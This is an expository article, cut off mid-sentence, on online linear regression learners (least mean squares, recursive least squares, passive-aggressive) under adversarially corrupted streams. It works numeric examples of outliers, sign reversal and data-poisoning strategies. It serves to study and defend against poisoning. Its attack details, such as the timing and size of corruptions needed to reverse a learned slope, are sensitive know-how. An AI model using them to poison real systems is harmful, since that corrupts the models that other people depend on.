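# Online regression on adversarially corrupted data streams, and the effect of sample weighting

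## Learning a regression from a stream

Linear regression predicts a number from other numbers by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding up the products. It can predict a flat's rent from its floor area and distance to the centre, or tomorrow's electricity demand from the forecast temperature. In the ordinary version, an analyst has a fixed table of past cases and picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors over the whole table. Many applications have no fixed table because new data, such as meter readings, prices or clicks on advertisements, keep arriving, and the model has to make predictions in the meantime. An online learner updates its coefficients after each new case or small batch, without going back over all the past data.

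Someone who controls part of the stream can move the coefficients, and often nobody inspects a case before the learner uses it. One family of defences leaves the learner mostly unchanged but gives each case or batch a sample weight, a number that scales its influence on the fit.

*Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (Jacobsen and Cutkosky, 2024) describes the standard protocol, which runs in rounds. In round t, the learner receives a vector x_t of d covariates and predicts w_t·x_t from its current coefficients w_t. After predicting, it receives the response y_t, incurs the loss ½(y_t − w_t·x_t)², and updates its coefficients for the next round. The factor ½ simplifies the derivative. The pair (x_t, y_t) is one example, and r_t = y_t − w_t·x_t is its residual.

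The learner passes over a single stream once. Orabona (2019) points out in the textbook *Online Learning* that tuning a model's settings on validation data, as is usual, makes no sense here, because nobody can run the learner over the stream several times and keep the best run. Orabona also asks that a learner keep a summary of the past instead of a complete record. The size of this summary varies considerably between the common learners.

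### Three update rules

Least mean squares, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff introduced in 1960, keeps the least. It moves the coefficients along the covariates, in proportion to the residual:

w_{t+1} = w_t + γ r_t x_t

Here γ is a small positive step size. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is −r_t x_t, so the rule takes one gradient descent step using only the latest example's loss. *On the Effectiveness of the z-Transform Method in Quadratic Optimization* (2025) states that, with independent random examples, least mean squares is exactly single-pass stochastic gradient descent on a quadratic cost.

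Between rounds the learner stores d coefficients and the step size, and can discard the example. Even an accelerated version of the method needs memory only of order d, according to *Accelerating Stochastic Gradient Descent For Least Squares Regression* (2017). Stochastic gradient descent therefore doesn't require access to previously seen data, although two recent papers on averaging an old model with a new one, *OLR-WA* (Abu-Shaira, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) and *OLR-WAA* (Abu-Shaira and Shi, 2025), state that it does. People often choose to make many passes over a stored dataset, but the update formula uses only the current example. The OLR-WA paper also prints the least-mean-squares update with the residual's sign reversed, which would push each prediction away from the response.

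Recursive least squares keeps more. Write A_t for the accumulated covariance matrix, a d-by-d table that starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix and gains the products of every pair of covariates with each example. Setting the forgetting term to zero and the weights to one in the general update of Lai and Bernstein (2023), in *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares*, gives

A_{t+1} = A_t + x_t x_tᵀ

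w_{t+1} = w_t + A_{t+1}⁻¹ x_t r_t

Compared with least mean squares, a matrix has taken the place of the step size. It makes the steps long in directions that earlier covariates hardly touched and short in directions they covered well. After every round the coefficients are the ones that minimise the sum of squared residuals over all examples so far, plus a penalty for straying from the starting values. So the learner reaches the same answer as a full refit without rereading anything. (Control engineers usually work with the inverse, P = A⁻¹, and call *that* the covariance matrix, which can confuse a reader who moves between the two literatures.)

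Recursive least squares needs storage and arithmetic of order d² per round. With 100 covariates, it stores a matrix of 10,000 entries in addition to the 100 coefficients that least mean squares stores. A common extension multiplies A_t by a forgetting factor λ, a number of at most 1, before adding the new example. An example k rounds older than the latest then counts λᵏ times as much. At λ = 1, older examples keep their full weight, and a smaller λ reduces their weight faster.

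Crammer, Dekel and colleagues (2006), in *Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms*, started from a different demand. Their learner does nothing at all while the prediction lies within a tolerance ε of the response. Outside that band, it moves to the nearest set of coefficients that would have brought the error down to ε:

w_{t+1} = w_t + sign(r_t) τ_t x_t, where τ_t = (|r_t| − ε) / ‖x_t‖²

Two gentler variants use a parameter C to limit the size of each update. PA-I caps τ_t at C, while PA-II adds 1/(2C) to the denominator. (The OLR-WA paper calls the basic rule PA-I and these variants PA-II and PA-III.) The method again stores d coefficients and a couple of settings. Although the basic rule and least mean squares are derived differently, the basic rule becomes least mean squares with a step size of 1/‖x_t‖² as ε shrinks to zero.

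None of these formulas contains a check on whether an example is genuine, so a false response enters through the residual in the same way as a true one.

### Noise, drift and corruption

A stream with a single covariate x, always +1 or −1, is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Clean examples have y = x, so they lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the true slope is 1. Sign-reversed examples have y = −x, as if the true slope were −1, so they lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

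Random noise is the mildest reason a response may fall off the line. In *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021) write the uncorrupted model as y_t = w*·x_t + ξ_t, where w* is the unknown vector of true coefficients and ξ_t is noise with mean zero. Such noise averages out, so if every response in the small stream carried independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, least squares on a thousand examples would still find the slope to within about 0.03.

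Drift is a change in the true relation between the covariates and the response. Lai and Bernstein let the true coefficients move by an unknown amount at each step, and use separate terms for errors in the responses and errors in the covariates. They prove that the estimation error eventually stays below a fixed bound, under conditions that include an upper limit on each of those terms and covariates that keep covering every direction.

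Corruption is a change that an adversary makes to an example, and the adversary has no reason to make these changes average to zero. Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, deliberately assume nothing about where bad feedback comes from and count outliers, mislabelled data and malicious interference together. This is sensible because a guarantee that holds against the worst interference also holds against accidents of the same size.

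Drift and corruption can produce identical data. Suppose 600 examples follow a slope of 1 and the next 400 follow a slope of −1. The learner should move quickly to −1 if the true relationship changed after example 600, but stay at 1 if someone began tampering with the data at that point. Because the data are the same in both cases, no calculation on them alone can determine which occurred. The learner's designer has to add an outside assumption, such as a limit on how many examples an attacker can corrupt or on how fast the true coefficients can plausibly change.

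Treating corruption as drift would mean that the "true" slope jumps to −1 for each reversed example and back again. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) gives two reasons against this treatment, in a related problem where a learner chooses one of several actions and sees only that action's reward. First, the corruption there depends on the action taken, so no set of coefficients fixed beforehand could reproduce it. Second, the score depends on the clean rewards, whatever the learner observed. The first reason does not apply to the ±1 stream, since a slope of −1 reproduces any reversed example perfectly, but the second does, because following every jump would not improve a learner's score.

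### Low regret with a wrong slope

Online learning theory usually scores a learner by regret: its total loss minus the total loss of some fixed set of coefficients u, typically the best one in hindsight,

R_T(u) = Σ ½(y_t − w_t·x_t)² − Σ ½(y_t − u·x_t)²

with both sums running over the T rounds. The appeal is that regret can stay small with no assumption whatever about the data. Orabona opens with a guessing game that has no covariates. An adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it and pays the squared difference. Guessing the average of all earlier numbers keeps the regret below 4 + 4 ln T for every possible sequence, even if the adversary picks each number after seeing the guess. The average works because it can't move much late in the game, and so it stays close to the best guess in hindsight.

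For regression the standard result of this type belongs to the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster, which Vovk and, independently, Azoury and Warmuth published in 2001. It is nearly recursive least squares. The difference is that it adds the new covariates to the matrix before predicting, as though they had already come with a response of 0, which pulls the prediction slightly towards zero:

w_t = (aI + Σ_{s≤t} x_s x_sᵀ)⁻¹ Σ_{s<t} y_s x_s

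The constant a > 0 sets the strength of the regularisation, the pull towards zero coefficients. For any sequence of examples and any u, Jacobsen and Cutkosky give the guarantee as

R_T(u) ≤ (a/2)‖u‖² + (d/2) · max y_t² · ln(1 + Σ‖x_t‖² / (ad))

The bound grows only with the logarithm of the length of the stream, and no learner can improve on it by more than a constant factor. But the largest squared response multiplies the logarithm, so a single response of 100 in a stream of ±1 responses makes that term 10,000 times larger. *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* (2026) notes that the standard bound also becomes trivial as *a* goes to zero and depends on the size of the largest covariates, and it removes both dependences under an additional smoothness assumption.

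To see what such a guarantee means on corrupted data, suppose an adversary reverses the responses in 400 of the small stream's 1,000 examples, spaced evenly. Since x² is always 1, the least-squares slope is the average of the products xy, which are +1 for clean examples and −1 for reversed ones. The slope is therefore 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The table compares three slopes by their mean squared error, first against the observed responses and then against the clean ones.

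| Slope | Error on observed responses | Error on clean responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always predict zero) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 (best in hindsight) | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 1 (the truth) | 1.60 | 0 |

With a = 1, the theorem guarantees that the forecaster's regret against the slope 0.2 is at most 0.02 + ½ ln 1001, or about 3.5 over the whole stream. The totals here include the factor ½. The slope 0.2 has a total loss of 480, so the forecaster's is at most about 483.5. The true slope has a total loss of 800, so the forecaster's regret against it is below −316, which is very good by the usual measure. But the forecaster's slope is about a fifth of the true slope, and its predictions on clean responses are off by about 0.8 every time.

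Jacobsen and Cutkosky warn that regret reflects accuracy only when its benchmark, some fixed set of coefficients, predicts well on average. No fixed set does so here, because the best line in hindsight barely beats predicting zero. In their own example, which concerns drift, the responses are −1 for the first half of a stream and +1 for the second. The forecaster settles on −1 and then adapts far too slowly, although its guarantee against any fixed prediction holds throughout.

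A different forecaster would not help much. Recursive least squares without forgetting also converges to 0.2, and least mean squares with a small step size fluctuates around that value. If a share p of the examples is reversed, the least-squares slope is 1 − 2p and the squared error on clean responses is 4p², or 0.04 when one example in ten is reversed and 0.25 when one in four is.

To keep corruption out of the error measure, predictions can be scored against what the responses would have been without the adversary, which gives the clean error. Chen and colleagues use Σ(w*·x_t − ŷ_t)², where ŷ_t is the learner's prediction, so that the target excludes random noise as well as corruption. They observe that without corruption, variants of ordinary least squares already keep this sum small, even online. Signal processing has a longer tradition of similar work. In adaptive filtering, the response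 is u·x_t plus a completely arbitrary disturbance, and *A Generalized Online Mirror Descent with Applications to Classification and Regression* (2013) uses a different notion of regret for this problem than for predicting y_t.

Allowing for corruption weakens the guarantees a learner can have. Zhang and Cutkosky study learners that receive altered gradients, and obtain regret of order ‖u‖G(√T + k), where G is a known limit on the size of the true gradients and k measures the total corruption. If the adversary makes a fixed number of bounded changes, the bound per round approaches zero as the stream grows, but if it corrupts a fixed share of the stream, as in the 40% example, k grows in proportion to T and the bound per round does not approach zero. They also report that when the coefficients may take any value, tiny amounts of corruption could cause extremely high regret in earlier algorithms.

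### What a sample weight can depend on

To give example t weight s_t, recursive least squares adds s_t x_t x_tᵀ to the matrix and multiplies the correction by s_t, while least mean squares multiplies its step size by s_t. Recursive least squares then minimises a weighted sum of squared residuals, and least mean squares takes steps to reduce it.

On the ±1 stream, the weighted least-squares slope is 1 − 2q, where q is the reversed examples' share of the total weight. Halving every weight leaves q at 40% and the slope at 0.2, while a scheme that cut q to 10% would raise the slope to 0.8. A weighting rule therefore helps only to the extent that the quantity it uses differs between clean and corrupted examples, and the proposals in the literature use quite different quantities.

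The simplest way to weight examples is by age. The forgetting factor gives older examples less weight regardless of their content, which suits drift, but it reduces q only if the corrupted examples happen to be the older ones. A designer can also set in advance how much weight the existing model gets relative to each new batch. This choice uses no evidence from the new data, so it is only as good as the designer's judgment about which source is more reliable.

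The leverage of an example is √(xᵀA⁻¹x), the norm of its covariate vector x under the inverse of the accumulated covariance matrix A. It measures how far x points in a direction that past data cover poorly, and it depends only on the covariates, not the response. A high-leverage example has few others to check it against. In the ±1 stream, leverage cannot distinguish examples, because at any given moment x = 1 and x = −1 have the same leverage, whether the example is clean or reversed.

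The residual takes the response into account. At the slope of 0.2, a clean example has a residual of size 0.8 and a reversed one 1.2, so the residual can help distinguish the two, though the difference is modest. However, the residuals come from a model that the corrupted examples have already helped to fit.

Finally, a learner can choose the weights of a whole batch together, looking for a set of examples that agree with one another. Under the streaming protocol, this requires storing the batch. Once recursive least squares has added an example to A and w, it can reduce the weight of all past examples together, but it can't lower the weight of that one example unless it kept a copy. Weights based on age, declared trust, leverage or the current residual don't require a stored batch because they are available when the example arrives.

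Papers use the word "confidence" for several different things. In the OLR-WA paper it means trust in older data, which the user expresses by giving the old model a larger weight. Abu-Shaira and Shi also apply it to individual points that an expert has verified. Crammer and colleagues, writing about classification, use it for the magnitude of the prediction, |w·x|, which depends on neither the source of the data nor the response. Two methods that weight by confidence may therefore have nothing in common, and only the formula for the weight shows what a given paper means by the word.

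## How one corrupted example moves the model

The three update rules use the response only through the residual, so the damage from a false response follows from the learner's settings. Suppose the model has already reached the true slope of 1 on the ±1 stream when an attacker submits one example with x = 1 and y = 101. The model predicts 1, so the residual is 100.

### The size of the shift

Least mean squares moves the coefficients by a distance of γ|r|‖x‖ on each example, where γ is the step size, r is the residual and x is the input. With a step size of 0.05, a corrupted example with |r|‖x‖ = 100 moves the slope by 5, from 1 to 6. Each later clean example multiplies the excess slope by 0.95, so half of it is gone after 14 rounds.

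The uncapped passive-aggressive rule moves the coefficients by (|r| − ε)/‖x‖. With a tolerance ε of 0.1, the slope jumps to 100.9. Crammer and colleagues warn that a single mislabelled example can cause several mistakes in later rounds. The ±1 stream has only one large mistake, since the next clean example pulls the slope back to 1.1. The slope then stays at 1.1 because an error of 0.1 is within the tolerance. Recovery can take much longer with more covariates, because each update moves the coefficients only along the current covariates. If the corrupted example had x = (1, 0) and the next hundred have x = (0, 1), those hundred examples do not correct the first coefficient.

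For a fixed residual, a shorter covariate vector x reduces the shift under least mean squares but increases it under the passive-aggressive learner. If the residual is still 100 but the covariate is 0.1 instead of 1, the least mean squares shift falls to 0.5, while the passive-aggressive shift rises to 999.

For recursive least squares, the shift is A_{t+1}⁻¹x r. In the ±1 stream, A is just the number of examples so far, ignoring its small starting value. If the corrupted example comes after 999 clean ones, the count is 1,000 and the slope moves by 0.1. The excess then shrinks as 100 divided by the number of examples, so it takes another 1,000 clean examples to halve it. The same corruption would have moved the slope by 50 if it had been the second example in the stream.

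A long clean history limits the effect of a corrupted example only in the directions that history covers. If h is the squared leverage of x just before the update, the prediction at x moves by r·h/(1 + h), which is close to the whole residual r when h is large. If the stream had a second covariate that was 0 in all 999 clean examples, and A started at 1 in that direction, an example with x = (0, 1) and a residual of 100 would have h = 1 and would move the second coefficient by 50.

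Forgetting also makes the learner more sensitive. At λ = 0.99 the weights in the ±1 stream add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in the long run, so the corrupted example moves the slope by 1. In that steady state the learner is identical to least mean squares with a step size of 0.01.

The table gives each learner's total squared clean error over the 1,000 clean, noise-free examples that follow the corrupted one. The last column gives the response that a single example at x = 1 would need to change the slope from 1 to −1. The passive-aggressive learners have ε = 0.1, and the two gentler variants have C = 0.1.

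| Learner | Shift | Excess after 100 clean examples | Total squared clean error | Response needed for slope −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least mean squares, step 0.05 | 5 | 0.03 | 256 | −39 |
| Passive-aggressive, uncapped | 99.9 | 0.1 | 9,990 | −1.1 |
| PA-I | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | none suffices |
| PA-II | 16.65 | 0.1 | 926 | −11.1 |
| Recursive least squares, no forgetting | 0.1 | 0.09 | 5 | −1,999 |
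| Recursive least squares, λ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.37 | 50 | −199 |

Even a corrupted response of ordinary size can cause a large error in the uncapped passive-aggressive learner. A sign-reversed example with x = 1 and y = −1 moves its slope from 1 to −0.9. The same example moves the slope to 0.9 in least mean squares and, after 999 examples, to 0.998 in recursive least squares.

### What the cap changes

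PA-I limits τ to C, so one example can move the coefficients by at most C‖x‖. Once τ reaches C, corrupting the response further doesn't increase the shift. For example, responses of 101 and one million both move the slope by 0.1. For every other learner in the table, the shift grows in proportion to the residual (or to the part of it beyond ε).

The cap also slows learning from clean examples. Starting from a slope of 0, PA-I with C = 0.1 needs nine clean examples to get within 0.1 of the truth, while the uncapped rule needs one. The limit on how far one example can move the slope also depends on the length of the covariate vector, so an attacker who can submit x = 100 with a sufficiently extreme response can move the slope by 10. A cap of 1,000 would never take effect in this example.

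PA-II uses the same parameter, C, but does not cap the shift. At C = 0.1, its extra term raises the denominator from 1 to 6, which cuts the shift to a sixth. A corrupted response six times as extreme therefore moves the model as far as the original would have without the extra term.

The worst-case theorems allow this behavior. For covariates of length 1, Crammer and colleagues prove that the uncapped learner's total squared loss, counting only the part of each error beyond ε, is at most (‖u‖ + 2√L)² for any fixed coefficients u, where L is the total loss of u computed the same way. Here L is about 9,980 for the true slope, all of it from the corrupted example. The learner's total is about twice that, because it incurs a large loss at the corrupted example and another at the next clean one. The bound is about 40,300.

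### A bound in proportion to the attacker's energy

On the evidence so far, recursive least squares with a long history looks much safer than least mean squares. Control theory supplies an argument for the opposite view. Write each response as y_t = u·x_t + v_t, where u holds the true coefficients and the disturbance v_t can be anything: noise, a modelling error or an attack. Let e_t = u·x_t − w_t·x_t be the clean error, and call the sum of the squares of a sequence its energy. As Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath showed in *H∞ Optimality of the LMS Algorithm* (1996), least mean squares satisfies

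Σ e_t² ≤ ‖u − w_1‖²/γ + Σ v_t²

for every possible sequence of disturbances, provided that the step size γ is below 1/‖x_t‖² for every covariate vector in the stream. The energy of the clean errors never exceeds the energy of the disturbances plus a fixed charge for a bad starting guess.

A few lines of algebra are enough to prove this. The residual is r_t = e_t + v_t, so one update changes the squared distance to the truth as follows:

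‖u − w_{t+1}‖² = ‖u − w_t‖² − 2γ r_t e_t + γ² r_t² ‖x_t‖²

If γ‖x_t‖² is at most 1, the last term is at most γ r_t². Substituting e_t + v_t for r_t then leaves

‖u − w_{t+1}‖² ≤ ‖u − w_t‖² − γ e_t² + γ v_t²

Whenever the clean error is larger than the disturbance, then, the coefficients move closer to the truth. Adding up the rounds gives the bound.

No learner can guarantee a ratio below 1. Suppose the true slope is 1, the learner starts at 0, and the attacker reports a response of 0 every time. The model's predictions match the reported responses, so there is no error to correct. In every round both the disturbance and the clean error have size 1. With γ = 0.05, the ratio of the two sides' energies after 1,000 rounds is 1,000/(20 + 1,000), or 0.98, and it approaches 1 as the stream continues. (The argument requires the squared lengths of the covariates to add up to infinity, so that the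 term for the starting guess becomes negligible.) Least mean squares is therefore minimax optimal, which means it has the smallest possible worst-case ratio. The H∞ in the paper's title is the control theorists' name for that worst case.

Recursive least squares lacks this guarantee. Hassibi and colleagues computed the worst case for both learners on a stream with a single covariate of +1 or −1. With a step size of 0.9, the worst-case figure for least mean squares stayed at 1, while the figure for recursive least squares was above 1 and grew with the number of observations. The worst disturbance for recursive least squares interfered with the true signal early on and then died away, but the learner's predictions remained biased. The outlier example shows how this can happen. If y = 101 arrives as the second example, recursive least squares still has an excess slope of 0.98 after 100 clean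 examples, because the matrix that made the early step large makes later corrections small. Least mean squares, which never changes its step size, has an excess slope of 0.03 by then.

The condition on the step size is essential. When Hassibi and colleagues raised the step size on the same stream to 1.5, above the limit of 1, the worst case for least mean squares became much worse than that for recursive least squares. An attacker who controls the covariates can violate the condition without changing the learner's settings. At γ = 0.05, examples with x = 10 give γx² = 5, and each multiplies the error in the slope by −4, even if its response is uncorrupted.

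Even where the condition holds, the theorem only limits total squared clean error in proportion to the energy of the corruption. The single outlier has an energy of 10,000, so the bound is 10,000, compared with the error of 256 in the table. Sign-reversed data are a more serious test. Each reversed response differs from the clean one by 2 and so has an energy of 4. For a learner that starts at 0, the bound on the earlier stream, with 400 of 1,000 examples reversed, is therefore 4 × 400 + 20 = 1,620. A model that always predicts zero has a total error of only 1,000. Least mean squares has a total of about 650, well within the bound, even though its slope is only about 0.2.

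The criterion does not reward an estimator for recognising a corrupted response. Hassibi and colleagues show this with a variant of the problem in which the learner estimates the clean response after seeing the observed one. Repeating the observed response is optimal in this variant, because the error is then exactly the disturbance, but they call this estimator "of no practical use". Normalised least mean squares is also optimal in this variant, and more sensible. It divides the step by 1 + γ‖x‖² and needs no condition on the step size. With ε = 0 and γ = 2C, it is exactly PA-II.

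Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath also concede that their worst-case disturbances are rather contrived. In a companion paper, *H∞ Optimality Criteria for LMS and Backpropagation*, they consider the result most applicable to data that arrive in real time and cannot be stored, as in online learning.

### A last batch far from the rest

Braverman, Hassidim and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Streaming Algorithms through Importance Sampling*, tested a late attack on working software. They drew batches of points around four fixed locations in the plane, whose best-fit line had a slope of −1. They placed the last batch far away, at (L, L), which changed the slope of the best-fit line for the whole stream to 1. According to the paper, L must be at least the square root of the number of batches for this to happen.

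A simplified version shows where the square root comes from. If n batches each contribute one point at (1, −1) and the last batch contributes one at (L, L), the least-squares slope through the origin is (L² − n)/(L² + n), which crosses zero at L = √n. With n = 100, the slope is zero at L = 10 and reaches 0.98 at L = 100. One corrupted point ten times as far from the origin as the others therefore cancels 100 uncorrupted points, because squared error gives distant points so much influence.

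The experiment compared the linear regression in River, a popular library for learning from streams, with a learner that keeps a sample of the rows. Before the last batch, both had fitted the line of slope −1, though River took several iterations. When the last batch arrived, River's line moved only part of the way towards the new line and its loss rose sharply. A point at (L, L) lies 2L above a line of slope −1, so its squared error is 4L², or 400 at L = 10. The sampling learner switched to the new line immediately, and its loss hardly changed.

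The method treats the covariates and response of each example as one row of d + 1 numbers. It gives each new row an importance score, which is essentially the row's squared leverage relative to the rows already in the sample. It keeps the row with probability proportional to this score, capped at 1, and scales up the rows it keeps so that the sample's sums of squares are correct on average. It then fits ordinary least squares to the sample. Near-duplicates of earlier rows have low scores, so most of them are dropped. Rows at (L, L) point in a direction where the sample has little data, so their scores are high and they are practically certain to be kept.

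Braverman and colleagues use "robust" to mean that the fit stays close to the best possible fit on all the data received, including the adversary's, so the learner withstood the attack by taking the attacker's batch fully into account. If the last batch was false and the true slope was still −1, the ranking by clean error is reversed. The sampling learner's slope has the wrong sign, which gives a squared clean error of 4x² at each covariate x, while River's slope is still between −1 and 1. A least-mean-squares step behaves like River's here. From a slope of −1, one point at (L, L) moves the slope by 2γL², which stops short of the new line exactly when γ is below 1/L², the limit in the theorem of Hassibi and colleagues.

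The theory behind the sampling learner concerns a different danger, an adversary who watches the sample and makes it unrepresentative. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, describe such an attack on a learner that keeps each number in a stream with the same probability. The adversary always submits a number larger than everything in the sample and smaller than everything the learner has rejected, so the sample ends up containing only the smallest numbers in the stream. Braverman and colleagues argue that importance sampling resists such manipulation because the learner makes a fresh random draw for each row after the adversary has committed to it.

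Kenneth-Mordoch and Sapir later disputed that claim in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Online Importance Sampling*. They object that the results do not beat trivial bounds in many instances, and they treat the question as open again. One weakness of the theorem is that the number of sampled rows it permits grows with the condition number of the data (the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value), which the adversary can influence. If the permitted number of rows exceeds the length of the stream, the learner might as well keep every row. The dispute doesn't affect the last-batch experiment, because the attacker there didn't use the learner's random draws.

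### Twenty negated gradients

Zhang and Cutkosky show that some learners go badly wrong even without the extreme responses or distant points used in all the examples above. Their test has a single coefficient w and the loss |w − 1| in each of 400 rounds, so the gradient is +1 when w is above 1 and −1 when it is below. In rounds 300 to 319, they reversed the sign of the gradient the learner received. In regression terms, x and the true response are always 1, and the attacker reports a response on the wrong side of the prediction. The corrupted gradients are the same size as the honest ones, so a limit on gradient size would let all 20 through.

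The learner in the test, the KT-bettor, is parameter-free, so nobody has to choose a step size. It treats each gradient as the outcome of a coin toss and its coefficient as a bet on the next toss. It bets a fraction of its accumulated winnings, and that fraction grows as the gradients agree with one another. A run of successful bets makes both the winnings and the coefficient grow exponentially, which lets the learner reach a distant solution quickly. If the fraction stayed at a tenth, 20 successful bets in a row would multiply the winnings by 6.7, and 40 would multiply them by 45.

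If the coefficient is slightly above 1 when the corruption begins, the true gradient would push it down, but the negated gradient pushes it up, and the learner counts this as a win. The learner then increases its stake, which moves the coefficient further from 1, and the next negated gradient counts as another win. Zhang and Cutkosky report that the coefficient deviated exponentially from 1 and that the learner's regret was high.

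A bounded domain would have prevented this. Let g_t be the true gradient and g̃_t the one the learner receives. The regret on the true gradients equals the regret on the received ones plus the sum of (g_t − g̃_t)·(w_t − u). If the coefficients are confined to a region of diameter D, the distance between w_t and u can't exceed D. Negating a gradient of size 1 changes it by 2, so 20 negations add at most 40D to the regret, even if the learner has no protection against corruption. Without a boundary, the distance between w_t and u has no fixed limit, and in this learner the corruption itself increases it.

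The missing boundary is harmful when combined with the growing stakes. A learner that took fixed steps of 0.05 along the gradient of the same loss would also have no boundary, but 20 negated gradients could move it by at most 1. Zhang and Cutkosky also repeated the test with k corrupted rounds out of k², for k from 20 to 70. The ratio of regret with corruption to regret without it increased with k, even though the corrupted share of the stream fell from 5% to about 1.4%.

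## What the attacker can change, and when no learner can cope

In the attacks described so far, one attacker reported a single response of 101, another placed a whole batch at (L, L), and a third negated 20 gradients in a row. Whether any learner can keep the clean error small depends on what the attacker can change, who picks the corrupted rounds, what the attacker knows, and how large the budget is.

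### Describing an attack

An attacker who tampers with electricity readings but not temperature forecasts changes only the responses. The covariates stay genuine, so the accumulated covariance matrix still correctly shows which directions the data cover. An attacker who can also change covariates can place examples far from the rest, as in the attack at (L, L), or fill a poorly covered direction with false data.

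The choice of corrupted rounds matters just as much. In Huber contamination, a model Peter Huber introduced in 1964, this choice is random. In the online version that Chen and colleagues use, the covariates arrive, the learner predicts, and a coin toss then corrupts the round with probability p. If the round is clean, the learner sees the true response plus noise. Otherwise the attacker supplies any response, and can base it on the covariates and everything that has happened so far. The attacker may also choose the covariates, but only before the coin toss, and the predictions for those covariates count towards the clean error. A stronger attacker corrupts a share p of the rounds and chooses which ones.

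An oblivious attacker fixes every change before the stream starts, while an adaptive one watches the learner and reacts. Adaptivity adds nothing if the learner is deterministic and the attacker knows the update rule and the whole stream, because the attacker can then simulate the learner in advance. Adaptivity helps the attacker when the learner randomises or the attacker can't foresee the rest of the stream.

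An attacker's budget can be measured in different units, and the choice of unit can change which of two attacks counts as larger. The 400 reversed responses from the ±1 stream are a larger attack than the single response of 101 when measured by number of examples (400 against 1) or by total size of the changes (800 against 100). The single response is larger when measured by energy, the sum of squared changes (10,000 against 1,600).

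Reversing the signs of a block of data is a response-only attack at positions the attacker chooses. It is oblivious, since negating a response requires no knowledge of the model, the true coefficients or future data. The attack corrupts many examples but changes each response by only 2|w*·x|, so no single response looks too large. Negating a response also negates its noise, which makes no difference if the noise is symmetric. If a coin toss decides which rounds are reversed, the attack is a case of Huber contamination.

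An attacker who can change only the covariates can flip the sign of x to get the same effect as flipping the sign of y, at least in a model without an intercept. Least mean squares and recursive least squares make the same update on (−x, y) as on (x, −y), because both rules depend only on products that stay the same when x and y both change sign.

### Attacks as planning problems

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) formulates the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker knows the whole stream, the update rule and any defence, and can alter at most K examples. In the semi-online setting, only the final model matters, as when a company trains on a stream before deploying the model. In the fully online setting, the attacker maximises the total harm over the models from all rounds. Altered examples must stay within a fixed box, which rules out huge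 outliers.

Semi-online attacks were tested on linear classifiers that learned from streams of 400 examples. The best attacks concentrated on the end of the stream when the step size was constant or shrank as 1/√t, and on the start when it shrank as 1/t.

The ±1 stream shows why. Under least mean squares, an example's influence on the final slope is its own step size multiplied, for each later round, by (1 − that round's step size). At a constant step size of 0.05, the last example has an influence of 0.05 and one from 100 rounds earlier has 0.0003. With a step size of 1/(4t) in round t, the fast schedule in most of their tests, the first of 400 examples has nearly 100 times the influence of the last.

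The learners with the fast schedule were also the most vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest this is because the final model depends heavily on a few early examples. They recommend averaging the models from many rounds, but did not test whether this helps.

In classification, where flipping labels is the counterpart of reversing signs, flipping did less damage than the best of the optimised changes to the same number of examples. A learner that copes with sign-reversed data may therefore still fail against an attacker who corrupts the same number of examples but can change them in more ways.

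*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) keeps the names of the two settings, but its attacker inserts examples instead of altering them. In the semi-online setting, the attacker knows the full stream and can insert examples anywhere. In the fully online setting, the attacker knows only the past, can insert examples only at preset positions, and tries to raise the loss on the clean examples. Results for "fully online" attacks in the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

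The later paper also examines learners that filter out suspicious examples. A filter that only limits the length of the covariate vector is weak, because the number of examples an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. The number grows the same way when an attacker uses sign-reversed data in regression. On the ±1 stream, with a step size of 0.05, each reversed example multiplies the distance between the slope and −1 by 0.95. It takes 59 reversed examples in a row to bring the slope from 1 to within 0.1 of −1, and another 45 to bring it within 0.01. No filter on the size of covariates or responses would stop these reversed examples.

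Some filters make a target unreachable. Wang and colleagues prove that no number of insertions can produce the target model if the permitted examples, all rewritten to carry the same label, lie within a convex region that contains no point in the direction from the starting model to the target. One way to restrict the permitted examples is to let the attacker submit only covariates and have a trusted annotator supply the response. In noise-free regression, this would make least mean squares safe if the step size meets the condition of Hassibi and colleagues, because each correct response moves the coefficients closer to their true values or leaves them unchanged.

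Real attackers rarely know what examples will come next, so Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treated the attack as a problem of control under uncertainty. The state consists of the current model and the incoming example, and the action is the altered example. Each round adds a penalty for the distance between the model and the attacker's goal, and another for the size of the alteration. The attacker tries to minimise the sum of these penalties, with later rounds counting slightly less.

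The attacker estimates the distribution of future examples from past ones, plans a sequence of alterations, carries out only the first, and then plans again. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard prove that not knowing the true distribution worsens the attacker's result by an amount at most proportional to the error in the estimate. The constant is large, so with the discount factor of 0.99 per round that they used, the bound is informative only when the estimated probabilities differ from the true ones by no more than about 0.01 in total.

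The attacks worked much better than this bound suggests. In a test on a clustering algorithm, the total cost was 3,643 without an attack, 1,265 for the planning attacker and 1,256 for an attacker who knew the whole stream. These two attackers made large alterations early to bring the model near their target, then kept it there with small ones. A greedy attacker, who minimised only the current round's cost, only reduced the total to 3,372. The greedy attack was also weak on all ten real-data streams, five of which fed a logistic regression. None of the attacked models was a linear regression.

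### A target with the opposite sign

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied the control problem for linear regression, where they could solve it exactly in the limit of large batches. A "teacher" supplies clean responses, a "student" learns from them by gradient descent, and an attacker changes the responses in between. The target of most interest here is the teacher with all its signs reversed. For that target, the attacker replaces each response y with

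(1 − a)y + a(−y) = (1 − 2a)y

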